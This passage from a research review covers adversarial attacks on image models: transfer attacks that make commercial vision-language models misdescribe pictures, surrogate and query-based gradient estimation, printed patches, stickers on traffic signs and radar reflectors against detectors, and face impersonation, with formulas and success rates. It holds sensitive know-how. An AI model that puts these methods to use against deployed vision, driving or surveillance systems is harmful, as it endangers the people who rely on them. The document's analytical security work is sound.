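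*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sorts attackers by whether their own model matches the target's data source, architecture and class balance, which is the proportion of training pictures with each label. Developers sometimes change the class balance to improve a model, so even an attacker who knows which public collection a developer used may train on a different mix. A leak of the final training set would give the attacker the exact mix.

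In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied the training data and the detection method separately. They studied three methods of detecting AI-generated pictures that all measure how well a generator can reconstruct a picture. They prepared each method for four generators, making 12 detectors. White-box attacks cut accuracy to nearly 0%. Attacks made using one detector still worked in almost all cases against another that used the same method but had learned from a different generator's pictures.

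When the attacker knew neither the method nor the generator, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. Half of the test pictures were real, so this is no better than guessing. The detectors gave the same answer, "real" or "generated", to almost every altered picture, rather than answering at random.

An attacker who wants to pass off generated pictures as real succeeds with almost all of them if the detector's fixed answer is "real", but with almost none if it is "generated".

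Jiang and colleagues investigated these fixed answers by giving the detectors pure noise. AEROBLADE always classified it as real, while DIRE always classified it as generated when trained on images from a generator called ADM. An attacker who knew the method and the training data could perhaps predict a detector's fixed answer, an advantage that average accuracy does not show.

### Twenty pictures instead of 1.2 million

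In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) showed how little data an attacker may need. Their attacker had only 20 pictures to learn from and no access to the target, its training set or its outputs. A classifier trained in the usual way on so few pictures mostly memorises them. Attacks made using such a classifier as a surrogate left the targets with 81% accuracy on average.

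The researchers got much better results by training the surrogate to redraw pictures. They took 20 pictures of two subjects and picked one picture of each subject as a prototype. The surrogate had to turn every picture into its subject's prototype, which it could do only by learning to tell the subjects apart. In the best version, it did this for 20 pairs of prototypes at once.

Attacks developed on this surrogate reduced the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers to 31%. Attacks developed on a standard classifier, trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets, reduced it to 36%. The standard surrogate worked better against only one target, ResNet-152, a larger version of its own architecture.

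The 1.2 million pictures may still have been useful. The small surrogate's attack included an extra step that improves transfer, while the standard surrogate apparently used a simpler method. The small surrogate also took a lot of work, because the attacker had to train a new one for each picture. The limit was generous, at about 25 steps out of 255.

The larger dataset helped more when the limit was tighter. Li and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, comparing a surrogate trained on 10 face pictures with one trained on millions.

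| Largest change to each value, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Accuracy left, 10 pictures | Accuracy left, millions of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| 0.08 | 33.7% | 21.9% |

The difference grew from 1 point to 12, which is consistent with better knowledge letting an attacker make smaller changes. The millions of faces may not have been Clarifai's training data, so the test measures how much having a lot of data helps an attacker rather than how much a leak would.

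*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that an attacker who can collect as many similar pictures as the developer used can build a surrogate similar to the target, so withholding the original pictures gives little protection. By that reasoning, a leak matters most when similar pictures are hard to find, as with images of a rare disease or of an army's own vehicles.

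Attackers also need pictures to calculate the change on, but these don't have to come from the target's training set. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single pattern that can be added to any picture to fool models that link images with text. Calculating the pattern on a different public collection lowered its average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%, and the choice of surrogate models mattered more.

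### What a dataset reveals without any gradient

Someone with a leaked dataset can also learn about the model by looking through the pictures and labels. The list of classes is the simplest thing to find, and the model can't name anything that isn't on it. In RAND's drone trial, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep and ran the video through three detectors that had no Jeep class. Two identified it as a vehicle, but the third often labelled it a building, even without any adversarial pattern.

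An attacker could have predicted from the class list that no detector would label the Jeep "Jeep", but not that one would label it "building". All three detectors still located the Jeep in most frames. The class list also helps with targeted attacks by showing which wrong labels are possible.

An attacker can also look for conditions that the training images barely cover. The best-documented example is DIRE, a detector of AI-generated images. It was almost perfect on images from the generator it was trained on, but Jiang and colleagues found that it did much worse on images from unfamiliar generators such as FLUX. An attacker who knew which generators the training set covered could use a different one.

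A gap in the training data does not always create a blind spot, though. The other two methods that Jiang and colleagues tested performed better on unfamiliar generators.

The evidence is weaker for weather, viewing angle and camouflage. The detector that misclassified the Jeep as a building was trained on satellite images of urban and semi-urban areas, while the trial used a drone over high desert. The unfamiliar terrain may have contributed to the error, but so may the different camera and the missing class. An attacker with the dataset could count the images taken in snow or from a low angle, then check whether a surrogate model fails in those conditions. It is conjecture that anyone has planned a real evasion this way.

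Models can also rely on accidental cues, details that separate the training pictures but have little to do with the subject. Demontis and colleagues found one in a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. One tree distinguished 8s from 9s by checking whether a particular pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning anything other than pure black. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the tree gave the wrong answer.

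The method that builds these trees takes its thresholds from values in the training pictures, so someone with the pictures could search for pixels that are nearly always black in one digit and not in the other. However, the researchers found this cue by examining the trees, so we can only infer that the data alone would have been enough. It is also conjecture that an attacker could find such a cue in a leaked dataset and use it against a product.

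### Leaked faces and templates

Face recognition involves two sets of pictures. The developer trains the model on the first set, which often comes from a research collection. The second set shows the people whom the operator then enrols for the system to recognise, such as a company's staff. For each enrolled person, the system stores a template, a list of numbers that the model calculates from a photograph. When someone appears at the camera, the system calculates a new template and accepts the person if that template is close enough to a stored one.

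A leak of the first set would mainly help an attacker build a surrogate. A leak of enrolment photographs would also show whom to impersonate and what they look like. The attacker could use a surrogate f to alter their own picture x until its template resembled that of an enrolled person's photograph p, by raising:

cos( f(x + δ), f(p) )

Impersonation is generally harder than avoiding recognition, because an impersonator has to bring a template close to one particular person's, while someone avoiding recognition only has to move it away from their own, in any direction. Li and colleagues tested only the easier task, making Clarifai's service fail to recognise celebrities, so their 15.4% is not evidence that 10 pictures are enough to impersonate someone.

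Leaked photographs would work with any surrogate model, because the attacker can calculate new templates from them. Leaked templates are less useful on their own, since another model would give the same face different numbers. An attacker who also had the weights of the model that produced the templates could use them directly as targets.

Any claim that someone has used a leaked enrolment set to calculate an adversarial impersonation is conjecture. An impersonator may not need one, because photographs of many people are already online. A leaked set would be most useful for finding out who is enrolled and for impersonating people who have few public pictures.

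## How well do attacks work with neither the weights nor the training data?

An attacker with no leaked material can still get a gradient, either by computing it on a public model and hoping that the attack transfers, or by estimating it by sending pictures to the target and comparing the answers. Attacks computed on public models now work well against leading commercial models. When each pixel value may change by up to 16 steps out of 255, these attacks make the models describe a picture as something else at rates ranging from about half the time to nearly always. With a limit of 4 steps, they succeed 20% of the time or less on most of the models tested.

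### Computing the attack on public encoders

Most recent attacks of this kind target vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model writes the answer from them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their encoders secret, but anyone can download encoders from the CLIP family, which learned by matching pictures to captions. An encoder can also summarize a whole picture as one list of numbers, called its embedding. Pictures with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions.

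Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which much of the later work builds on. The attacker chooses a source picture x to alter and a target picture t that shows what the model should describe instead. The attack then looks for a change δ, within the limit ε, that raises this similarity:

S = (1/m) · Σ cos( fⱼ(C(x + δ)), fⱼ(C′(t)) )

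Here the fⱼ are m public encoders, and C and C′ take a random crop of each picture and enlarge the crop to full size. The attack takes 300 small steps along the sign of the gradient, with new random crops at each step.

Averaging over several surrogate encoders favours changes that all of them respond to, and an unknown encoder is more likely to respond to those changes too. Using only one encoder cut success by about 40%. The random cropping matters even more. Without it, the altered picture matched the target more closely on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often, because the change exploited quirks of the surrogates. With cropping, each piece has to resemble the target on its own, so recognisable shapes build up in the picture.

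Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that much of M-Attack's computation was wasted. Its gradients were almost at right angles from one step to the next, even though the crops overlapped. These encoders divide an image into a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes what falls into every square.

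Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over K crops at each step. If single-crop gradients have variance σ² and their deviations from the mean have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most:

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K

Averaging over the usual 10 crops removes up to 90% of the variance if the deviations are uncorrelated, and less if they are correlated. M-Attack-V2 also aims at two extra pictures that resemble the target and carries part of each gradient over to later steps.

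### Results on commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 100 pairs of pictures, with a limit of 16 steps. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a score of at least 0.3 as a success. In a stricter test, the description of the altered picture had to match every keyword people had assigned to the target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".

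| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 99% |

The two extra surrogates are small public models that are not CLIP encoders. Adding them raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, a smaller gain than the 20 to 52 points from switching to M-Attack-V2.

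Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o but 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's models have since become more resistant to the same attack, and Anthropic's less resistant. The researchers used a newer model as the judge in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain why the results moved in opposite directions. Perhaps Anthropic's current encoder responds more like public encoders than its predecessor did.

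These figures are rough. M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna ranged from 58% to 79% in other runs in the same paper, some with different step sizes. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave success rates of 52% to 61% on the three GPT-6 models, 88% on Gemini and 97% on Grok.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, required a similarity of 0.5 and still succeeded with most pictures. Their attack also groups the patches of each picture into ten clusters and pulls matching clusters together, giving less weight to clusters without a good match. In August 2026 they tried it on five commercial models with 1,000 pairs each. Success rates ranged from 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash and averaged 67%.

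M-Attack-V2 averaged 42% in that test, slightly behind a rival attack, MPCAttack. Zhao and colleagues had found M-Attack-V2 far ahead of MPCAttack on the GPT-6 models, even when both used the same surrogates. Each team also ranks its own method first, so it is unclear which attack is best.

People often miss the changes. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to pick out the altered pictures from a mix of altered and clean ones, the participants found 42% of those made with a limit of 16 steps and 27% of those made with a limit of 8. The attack also succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons about pictures, even though o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area.

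It is easier to make a model describe an image incorrectly than to make it comply with a harmful request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites experiments in which images designed to produce such compliance barely transferred to other models, even when researchers had developed them on eight models at once.

All these attacks need a new calculation for each picture. *X-Transfer Attacks* avoids this by adding the same pattern to every picture, with a limit of 12 steps. While computing the pattern, the method repeatedly selects from a pool the encoders that the pattern currently fools least, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Enlarging the pool from 16 encoders to 64 raised the average success rate on encoders outside the pool from 69% to 76%.

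That success is untargeted and is measured by how far performance drops. The pattern from the largest pool lowered the caption scores of four open vision-language models by 29% to 64% on one standard collection. The researchers did not test commercial models.

### Products built on public models

Many proprietary models are partly public, because developers often download a public image encoder and fine-tune it (train it further for their own purpose). Anyone attacking such a product, as Huang and Chen did with phone apps, therefore has access to weights similar to the product's own.

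*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an attack works when it uses only the public part of a model. The targets included LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model built on OpenAI's CLIP encoder. The attacker used only the encoder and changed the picture to make the encoder's output for each patch as different as possible from its output for the original. The white-box attackers could also use the language model, the question and the correct answer. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores, where lower means more damage.

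| Attack | Captions, COCO pictures | Captions, Flickr pictures | Questions about text in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| White-box, standard | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| White-box, several attacks combined | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Encoder only, limit of 4 steps | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 |

An attack that used only the encoder did 96% as much damage as the strongest white-box attack on the COCO captions, and 73% as much on the questions about text. It also took about a fifth of the time to compute for the COCO pictures. Keeping the language model secret would therefore give a product like this little protection from an attacker who only wants it to fail. The attack was untargeted, so we can't tell from it how well an attacker could make the product give a particular wrong answer.

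LLaVA-1.5 is a favourable case for the attacker because its encoder is the public one. If a developer fine-tunes the encoder, the attacker's copy no longer matches it exactly. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes this situation, where the attacker has the base model but not the fine-tuned weights. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder task, which is to make the product give one particular wrong label. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attacks on a base model can survive fine-tuning, and proposes a defence for developers who cannot control how the base model was trained.

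Experiments by Mamede and colleagues on detectors of faked images support that assumption, because one of their attacks worked much better when the surrogate shared the target's pretraining. But attacks sometimes fail, most clearly when the developer fine-tunes the encoder specifically to resist them.

### Robust models as surrogates

Mei and colleagues also prepared attacks on two versions of the CLIP encoder, the original and one that other researchers had fine-tuned with adversarial training. They then tried the altered pictures on several vision-language models. The limit was 8 steps for the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and 16 for the others. The numbers are again caption scores.

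| Target model | No attack | Attack made on original CLIP | Attack made on robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with robust CLIP | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

An attack built against the original encoder was almost useless against the adversarially fine-tuned version. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant to remove the weaknesses that such attacks exploit, and it probably leaves more of them in place.

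The robust encoder was a much better surrogate for every model with a different encoder. Against MiniGPT-4, it raised the damage from 43% of the original score to 91%. Mei and colleagues found that fine noise did not work on the robust encoder, so the attack had to make larger changes to the features the encoder extracts from a picture. Other encoders probably use many of the same features, whereas weaknesses to fine noise tend to be specific to one model.

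In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found the same effect in ordinary image classifiers. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with the standard versions. The main test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They altered 2,000 photographs with a limit of 16 steps and measured how many the targets still classified correctly.

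| Surrogate | Accuracy left, standard targets | Accuracy left, adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

A robust surrogate gained the attacker 35 points against robust targets but only 6 against standard ones. Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures too, so the attack doesn't account for all of their 13.2%. That doesn't affect the comparison between surrogates, because both were used against the same targets.

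Awad and colleagues warn that publishing a robust model may give attackers a better tool against other developers' models. In this experiment, though, the advantage was small against models without adversarial training, which probably includes most deployed models.

### Querying the target

An attacker who can send the target enough pictures doesn't need a surrogate. In a score-based attack, the target returns a score or probability with each answer, and the attacker uses these to estimate the gradient. The attacker adds a small random pattern u to the picture, then subtracts it from the original picture, and compares the two losses. Repeating this with n patterns gives:

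g ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] / (2σ) · uᵢ

Here σ sets the size of the test patterns, and each pattern requires two queries. The estimate moves towards patterns that raise the loss and away from patterns that lower it. The attacker then takes a step as in PGD and estimates again.

Score-based attacks on ordinary classifiers typically need between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of queries per picture. Testing each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical picture separately would take more than 150,000 queries for one gradient, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that a rough estimate is enough, even when some of the gradient's signs are wrong.

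A label-only attack gets less information from each query, because most small changes to a picture do not alter its label. The attacker starts with a picture that already gets the desired wrong answer and moves it towards the original until the answer is about to change. The attacker then tries small random variations to find which directions keep the wrong answer, follows those directions, moves closer to the original and repeats. This usually takes thousands or tens of thousands of queries, and some early targeted attacks took millions.

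If the attacker stops too soon, the changes to the image are still visible. In *Keep on Swimming*, Collado and Stangl (2024) tried HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, on a system that reads the amounts on handwritten cheques. The system read 25.86 as 100.00, but the noise was too obvious for the attack to be useful.

Operators can hinder attacks that rely on queries by returning only the label, charging for each request or limiting the number of requests per account. At one query a second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours, but with a limit of 100 a day they take more than three months. An operator can also store a fingerprint of each recent picture and flag accounts that send many nearly identical ones, which ordinary users rarely do. An attacker can partly get around these limits by using many accounts.

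None of this helps when the model runs on the attacker's own phone, and it does little against transfer attacks, which can work with a single upload. An attacker can also prepare several pictures on public models and send each to the target once to see which ones work. If each picture had an independent 50% chance of working, three would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

### Systems with open and closed parts

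Collado and Stangl had more success with the cheque reader when they combined queries with a public model. The system's first model finds the amount on the cheque and crops the picture around it, and the second reads the number. They treated the first as closed, observing only its output, but the second was a public Microsoft model whose image encoder they could use to calculate gradients.

Altering the number may also shift the crop, which can spoil the attack on the second model. The method computes a change to the cropped number, pastes the result back into the whole cheque and runs the first model on it again. If the crop has moved, the attack continues from the new crop.

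The method made the system read one particular wrong amount on 16 of 20 cheques. Averaging the gradient over random crops, the usual way to make an attack survive cropping, worked on 5, and ignoring the first model worked on 1. The sample is small, but the difference between 16 and 5 is too large to attribute to chance. Collado and Stangl did not report how many queries the method needed, so a strict query limit might still stop it.

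Hiding one component therefore does not protect a system if the component that makes the decision is public and the attacker can see the hidden component's output. Many products don't reveal that output, which would make the attack harder.

### What stolen weights would add

Nobody outside OpenAI can run a white-box attack on GPT-6 Astra, so the value of its weights to an attacker has to be estimated. White-box attacks on phone models succeeded about 99% of the time in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. If the same holds for commercial vision-language models, the gap is roughly the difference between the black-box result and 100%. It depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the picture, as Zhao and colleagues found with M-Attack-V2:

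| Model | Limit of 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

With 16 steps, the weights of Grok 4.7 would add almost nothing, and those of the GPT-6 models would add perhaps 30 to 40 points. With 4 steps, the weights would add about 80 points or more for every model except Grok. The weights therefore help an attacker most when the changes must stay very small. RAND's experiment on CIFAR-10, where inside knowledge added little, resembles the 16-step results in this table.

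The gap also grows when the attacker needs a specific mistake, as Zhou and colleagues found with phone models. M-Attack-V2 scored only 16% to 20% against the GPT-6 models on the stricter keyword test.

Processing the picture before the model receives it widens the gap further. Jia and colleagues found that saving pictures as JPEGs lowered their attack's success rate only from 86% to 80%, but a program that reconstructs the picture lowered it to 59%. A much stronger treatment, which adds noise and has an image generator remove it, cut M-Attack-V2's success rate to 6–8% on three older commercial models. An attacker who knew the exact processing could include it in the gradient calculation, but would have to learn it from the product's code, not the weights.

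Different encoders also focus on different parts of the same picture, which *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) identifies as one reason attacks transfer poorly between vision-language models. Poor transfer matters most for specialised systems, which have fewer similar public models. For example, Mamede and colleagues found that attacks seldom transferred between the faked-image detectors they tested, although the strongest white-box attacks on similar detectors nearly always succeed.

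The evidence is weakest for military and other unusual imagery. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 73% to 97% of the time with overhead photographs and chest X-rays, but only general-purpose commercial models were tested. Those results do not show how well the attack would work against a model trained only on such images. They also provide little evidence about object detectors, which score many overlapping regions of a scene, so an attacker hiding an object has to lower the score of every region that contains it.

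None of these studies tested thermal cameras or radar. CLIP encoders were trained mostly on ordinary captioned pictures, so they are probably poor surrogates for models that use those sensors. An attacker would have to collect suitable images and train a surrogate, so leaked weights would save more work than they would for a system that handles everyday photographs.

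## Do these attacks work in the field, and does anyone use them?

Most attempts to fool a camera outdoors fail when the distance or angle changes, or when the product does more than process one frame at a time, though a few succeed every time. No public report appears to describe a criminal or an army using leaked weights or training data against a deployed vision system. The people known to have fooled face recognition to make money used wigs and fake camera feeds.

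### A Jeep seen from a drone

In the outdoor part of their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 ft. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. These were white-box attacks, which assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the three detectors.

The researchers first pasted patches into image files, which cut detection to nearly zero on all three detectors. Printed patches were much less effective outdoors. In the published frames from about 100 ft, two of the detectors marked the Jeep as two separate objects, so the patches kept those detectors from outlining it correctly but didn't hide it. Above about 100 ft, the patches stopped interfering with detection. The study gives no success rate for the printed patches.

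The main cause was distance. A patch relies on fine colour contrasts, which a camera averages out when several fall on one pixel. Suppose the drone's frame was 1,080 pixels high and covered a length of ground equal to the drone's altitude. A patch 3 ft wide would then span about 32 pixels at 100 ft, but only 8 at 400 ft. The researchers designed one patch to work at different sizes, but even that patch would lose any contrasts too fine for the camera to record.

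Viewing angle also matters, because a flat patch on a roof looks only about a third as deep from 20 degrees above the horizon as it does from directly overhead. Sun and shade shift the colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour a file can hold. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributed.

The drop from digital to printed patches reflects a new landscape and a new camera as well as printing, because the researchers had pasted the digital patches into pictures from the detectors' own training sets.

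A military aircraft would usually watch from much farther away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for an aircraft at 25,000 ft and about 250 km from its target, a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. A patch of that size might protect a building, but not a moving vehicle. With the drone's camera, a patch that works at 100 ft would have to be 250 times as wide to work at 25,000 ft. Surveillance cameras have longer lenses, so the real factor is smaller, but the attacker rarely knows which camera will be watching or from where.

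### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Video gives a detector many chances. Zhang and colleagues imagine a patch that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, which is far better than anything in their trial. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames a second the average time between detections is:

1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

They conclude that a clever program could build an accurate track of the vehicle from these detections. They add in a note that the estimate assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a detection in one frame doesn't make one in the next more likely.

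Without this assumption, the patch still fails in an average of one frame in 100, but the failures may not be evenly spaced. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so a patch that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next few. It might fail for 30 frames in a row and then hide the vehicle for 99 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, the vehicle would travel about 1.3 kilometres in that time, compared with about 45 metres in the 3.3 seconds between evenly spaced failures.

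Bursts can also help the defender. To avoid false alarms, a tracking program may ignore an object until the detector has found it in, say, three frames in a row. If errors were independent from frame to frame, three detections in a row would occur about once in a million frames, or every nine hours, whereas one burst of 30 detections would start a track at once. The 3.3-second figure is a fair reason to think video is harder to fool than a photograph, but it does not predict how long a patch could hide a vehicle.

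### Radar and reflectors

Zhang and colleagues also studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through vegetation. A printed pattern does not fool it, but an attacker can use corner reflectors, cheap shapes that send the radar signal back to its source and show up as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

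The researchers simulated the reflectors in this test by adding calculated reflections to radar pictures of military vehicles. A detector had to locate each vehicle and identify it as one of ten types. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0% to 100% and accounts for errors in both position and label.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
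| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of the vehicles | 32% |
| The same, after retraining the detector | 56% |

This attack needs no gradient, because the attacker only has to put the reflector on the vehicle. Access to the model might help the attacker choose the best position. But when the researchers tried every position for three reflectors on a few pictures, the best arrangement was a cluster near one vehicle, which an attacker might well have guessed without the model.

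Retraining restored almost all of the detector's performance, but only against the kind of reflector it had been trained on. Zhang and colleagues did not test reflectors large enough to hide a vehicle's echo completely, and retraining cannot help a detector find a vehicle that leaves no trace in the image. The defender must also notice the attack before retraining, which should be easy here because bright spots in radar images usually indicate man-made objects and attract attention.

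### Stickers on traffic signs

The most direct evidence about products on sale comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. The attacks used stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign.

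The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so these were black-box attacks. They computed the stickers using two public detectors as surrogates, placed the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past each one three times. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others recognised only one, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

The car displayed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and never in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that their inventors had reported for transfer between research models. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because on the models they were designed for, two of the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals and the third did better.

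The 6.7% average understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker can choose the sticker. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function. Without any leaked material, someone who tried all six stop-sign designs on that car would have found two that worked every time. Only two of the four cars had a stop-sign function, which is too few to show how common this weakness is.

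Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because they counted all the sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four.

Driving slowly probably helped the cars resist the attack. At 5 miles an hour, the limit on the roof, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 miles an hour it takes less than 4 seconds, so its camera captures far fewer frames in which the sticker could fail.

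### What a car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a hidden sign in memory until they had passed its location. The team showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. The three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

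Such memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car gets m separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

P(hide) = xᵐ

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the detector on each of five independent tries. Hiding a sign requires all five to succeed, which happens 3% of the time, while faking one requires only a single success, which happens 97% of the time. Raising the chance per try to 90% increases the success rate to 59% for hiding and nearly 100% for faking. In principle, leaked weights should therefore be most useful to someone who wants to hide something.

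Like RAND's estimate for video, these formulas assume the chances are independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres probably works at 18 too, so the real chance of hiding a sign may be higher than they give.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the formulas to the three sticker attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), using measurements taken on research models at distances of up to 30 metres. The white-box columns show results for the models the researchers used to compute the stickers, and the transfer columns show averages over six other models.

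| Attack | White-box, average success per frame | White-box, sign hidden despite memory | Transfer, average success per frame | Transfer, sign hidden despite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The weights helped SIB a great deal, but RP2 and FTE did better without them after accounting for memory. The targets differed, though, and a few easily fooled models may have raised the transfer averages, so the comparison is not clean. White-box RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which gave the car time to recognise it. Even an attacker with the weights would have to compute a sticker that works at every distance.

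SIB's estimated success rate at making a model detect a sign that isn't there was 87.6% with the weights and 64.2% without them. An attacker therefore has a good chance even without a leak, at least against research models. The tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide signs.

Memory does not fully explain why the stickers failed on the cars. The only car without memory resisted all six stop-sign stickers, and two of the stickers fooled a car that had it. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones for the stickers to work. Wang and colleagues could not determine the cause because the makers keep these systems closed.

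### Tracking and several sensors

A self-driving car runs tracking, planning and control after detection. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet failed to change what the car did once these later steps were included. The tracker can keep track of an object through a few missed frames, and the car may need only one correct detection to begin braking.

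But the same paper cites a successful attack, in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react. Such a system steers continuously, so an attacker may only need to mislead it for a second or two.

Using several kinds of sensor makes an attack harder, since a pattern printed to fool a camera does not affect radar, but it does not guarantee safety. Zhang and colleagues examine the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and nobody had attacked it. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software never predicted that she was about to cross the car's path.

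By the same logic, an attacker might defeat a badly designed tracker without hiding the object. A pattern that kept switching the object's label between "bicycle" and "vehicle" could be enough, because each switch would erase the object's tracking history. Uber later changed its software to keep the history when the label changes.

### When the attacker controls the view

RAND's patches failed largely because the attacker couldn't control the distance or viewing angle. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that removes this difficulty by displaying the patch on a vehicle driving in front of the victim. The attacking vehicle uses satellite positioning to estimate the victim's location, adjusts its own position, and shows whichever prepared patch suits the next part of the route. It also obeys traffic lights and stop signs, so neither car breaks traffic rules.

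In a driving simulator, the attack led the victim to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes (87%). It also worked on a DonkeyCar, a small model car. These results are weak evidence about cars on the road, because a simulator leaves out many of the problems of glare, dirt and printing, and a model car is much simpler than a commercial one. But a physical attack is clearly more dangerous when the attacker can stay at the right distance and keep changing the pattern.

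An attacker standing in front of a fixed face-recognition camera has a similar advantage. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the US non-profit MITRE, lists a test in which a red team (people hired or assigned to act as attackers) used a printed patch to make a commercial face-identification service return a particular wrong identity. The team queried the service through an ordinary account to find out which people it could identify, then trained a surrogate model on public data and used it to compute the patch.

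Keen Lab's stickers, which steered a Tesla towards the wrong side of the road, also worked without gradients. The physical attacks that worked on products therefore relied on public surrogate models or trial and error. The best-informed attacker, the one in RAND's trial, did badly. Knowing the weights evidently matters less outdoors than controlling the scene.

### How many attackers could get access?

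From April to July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024).

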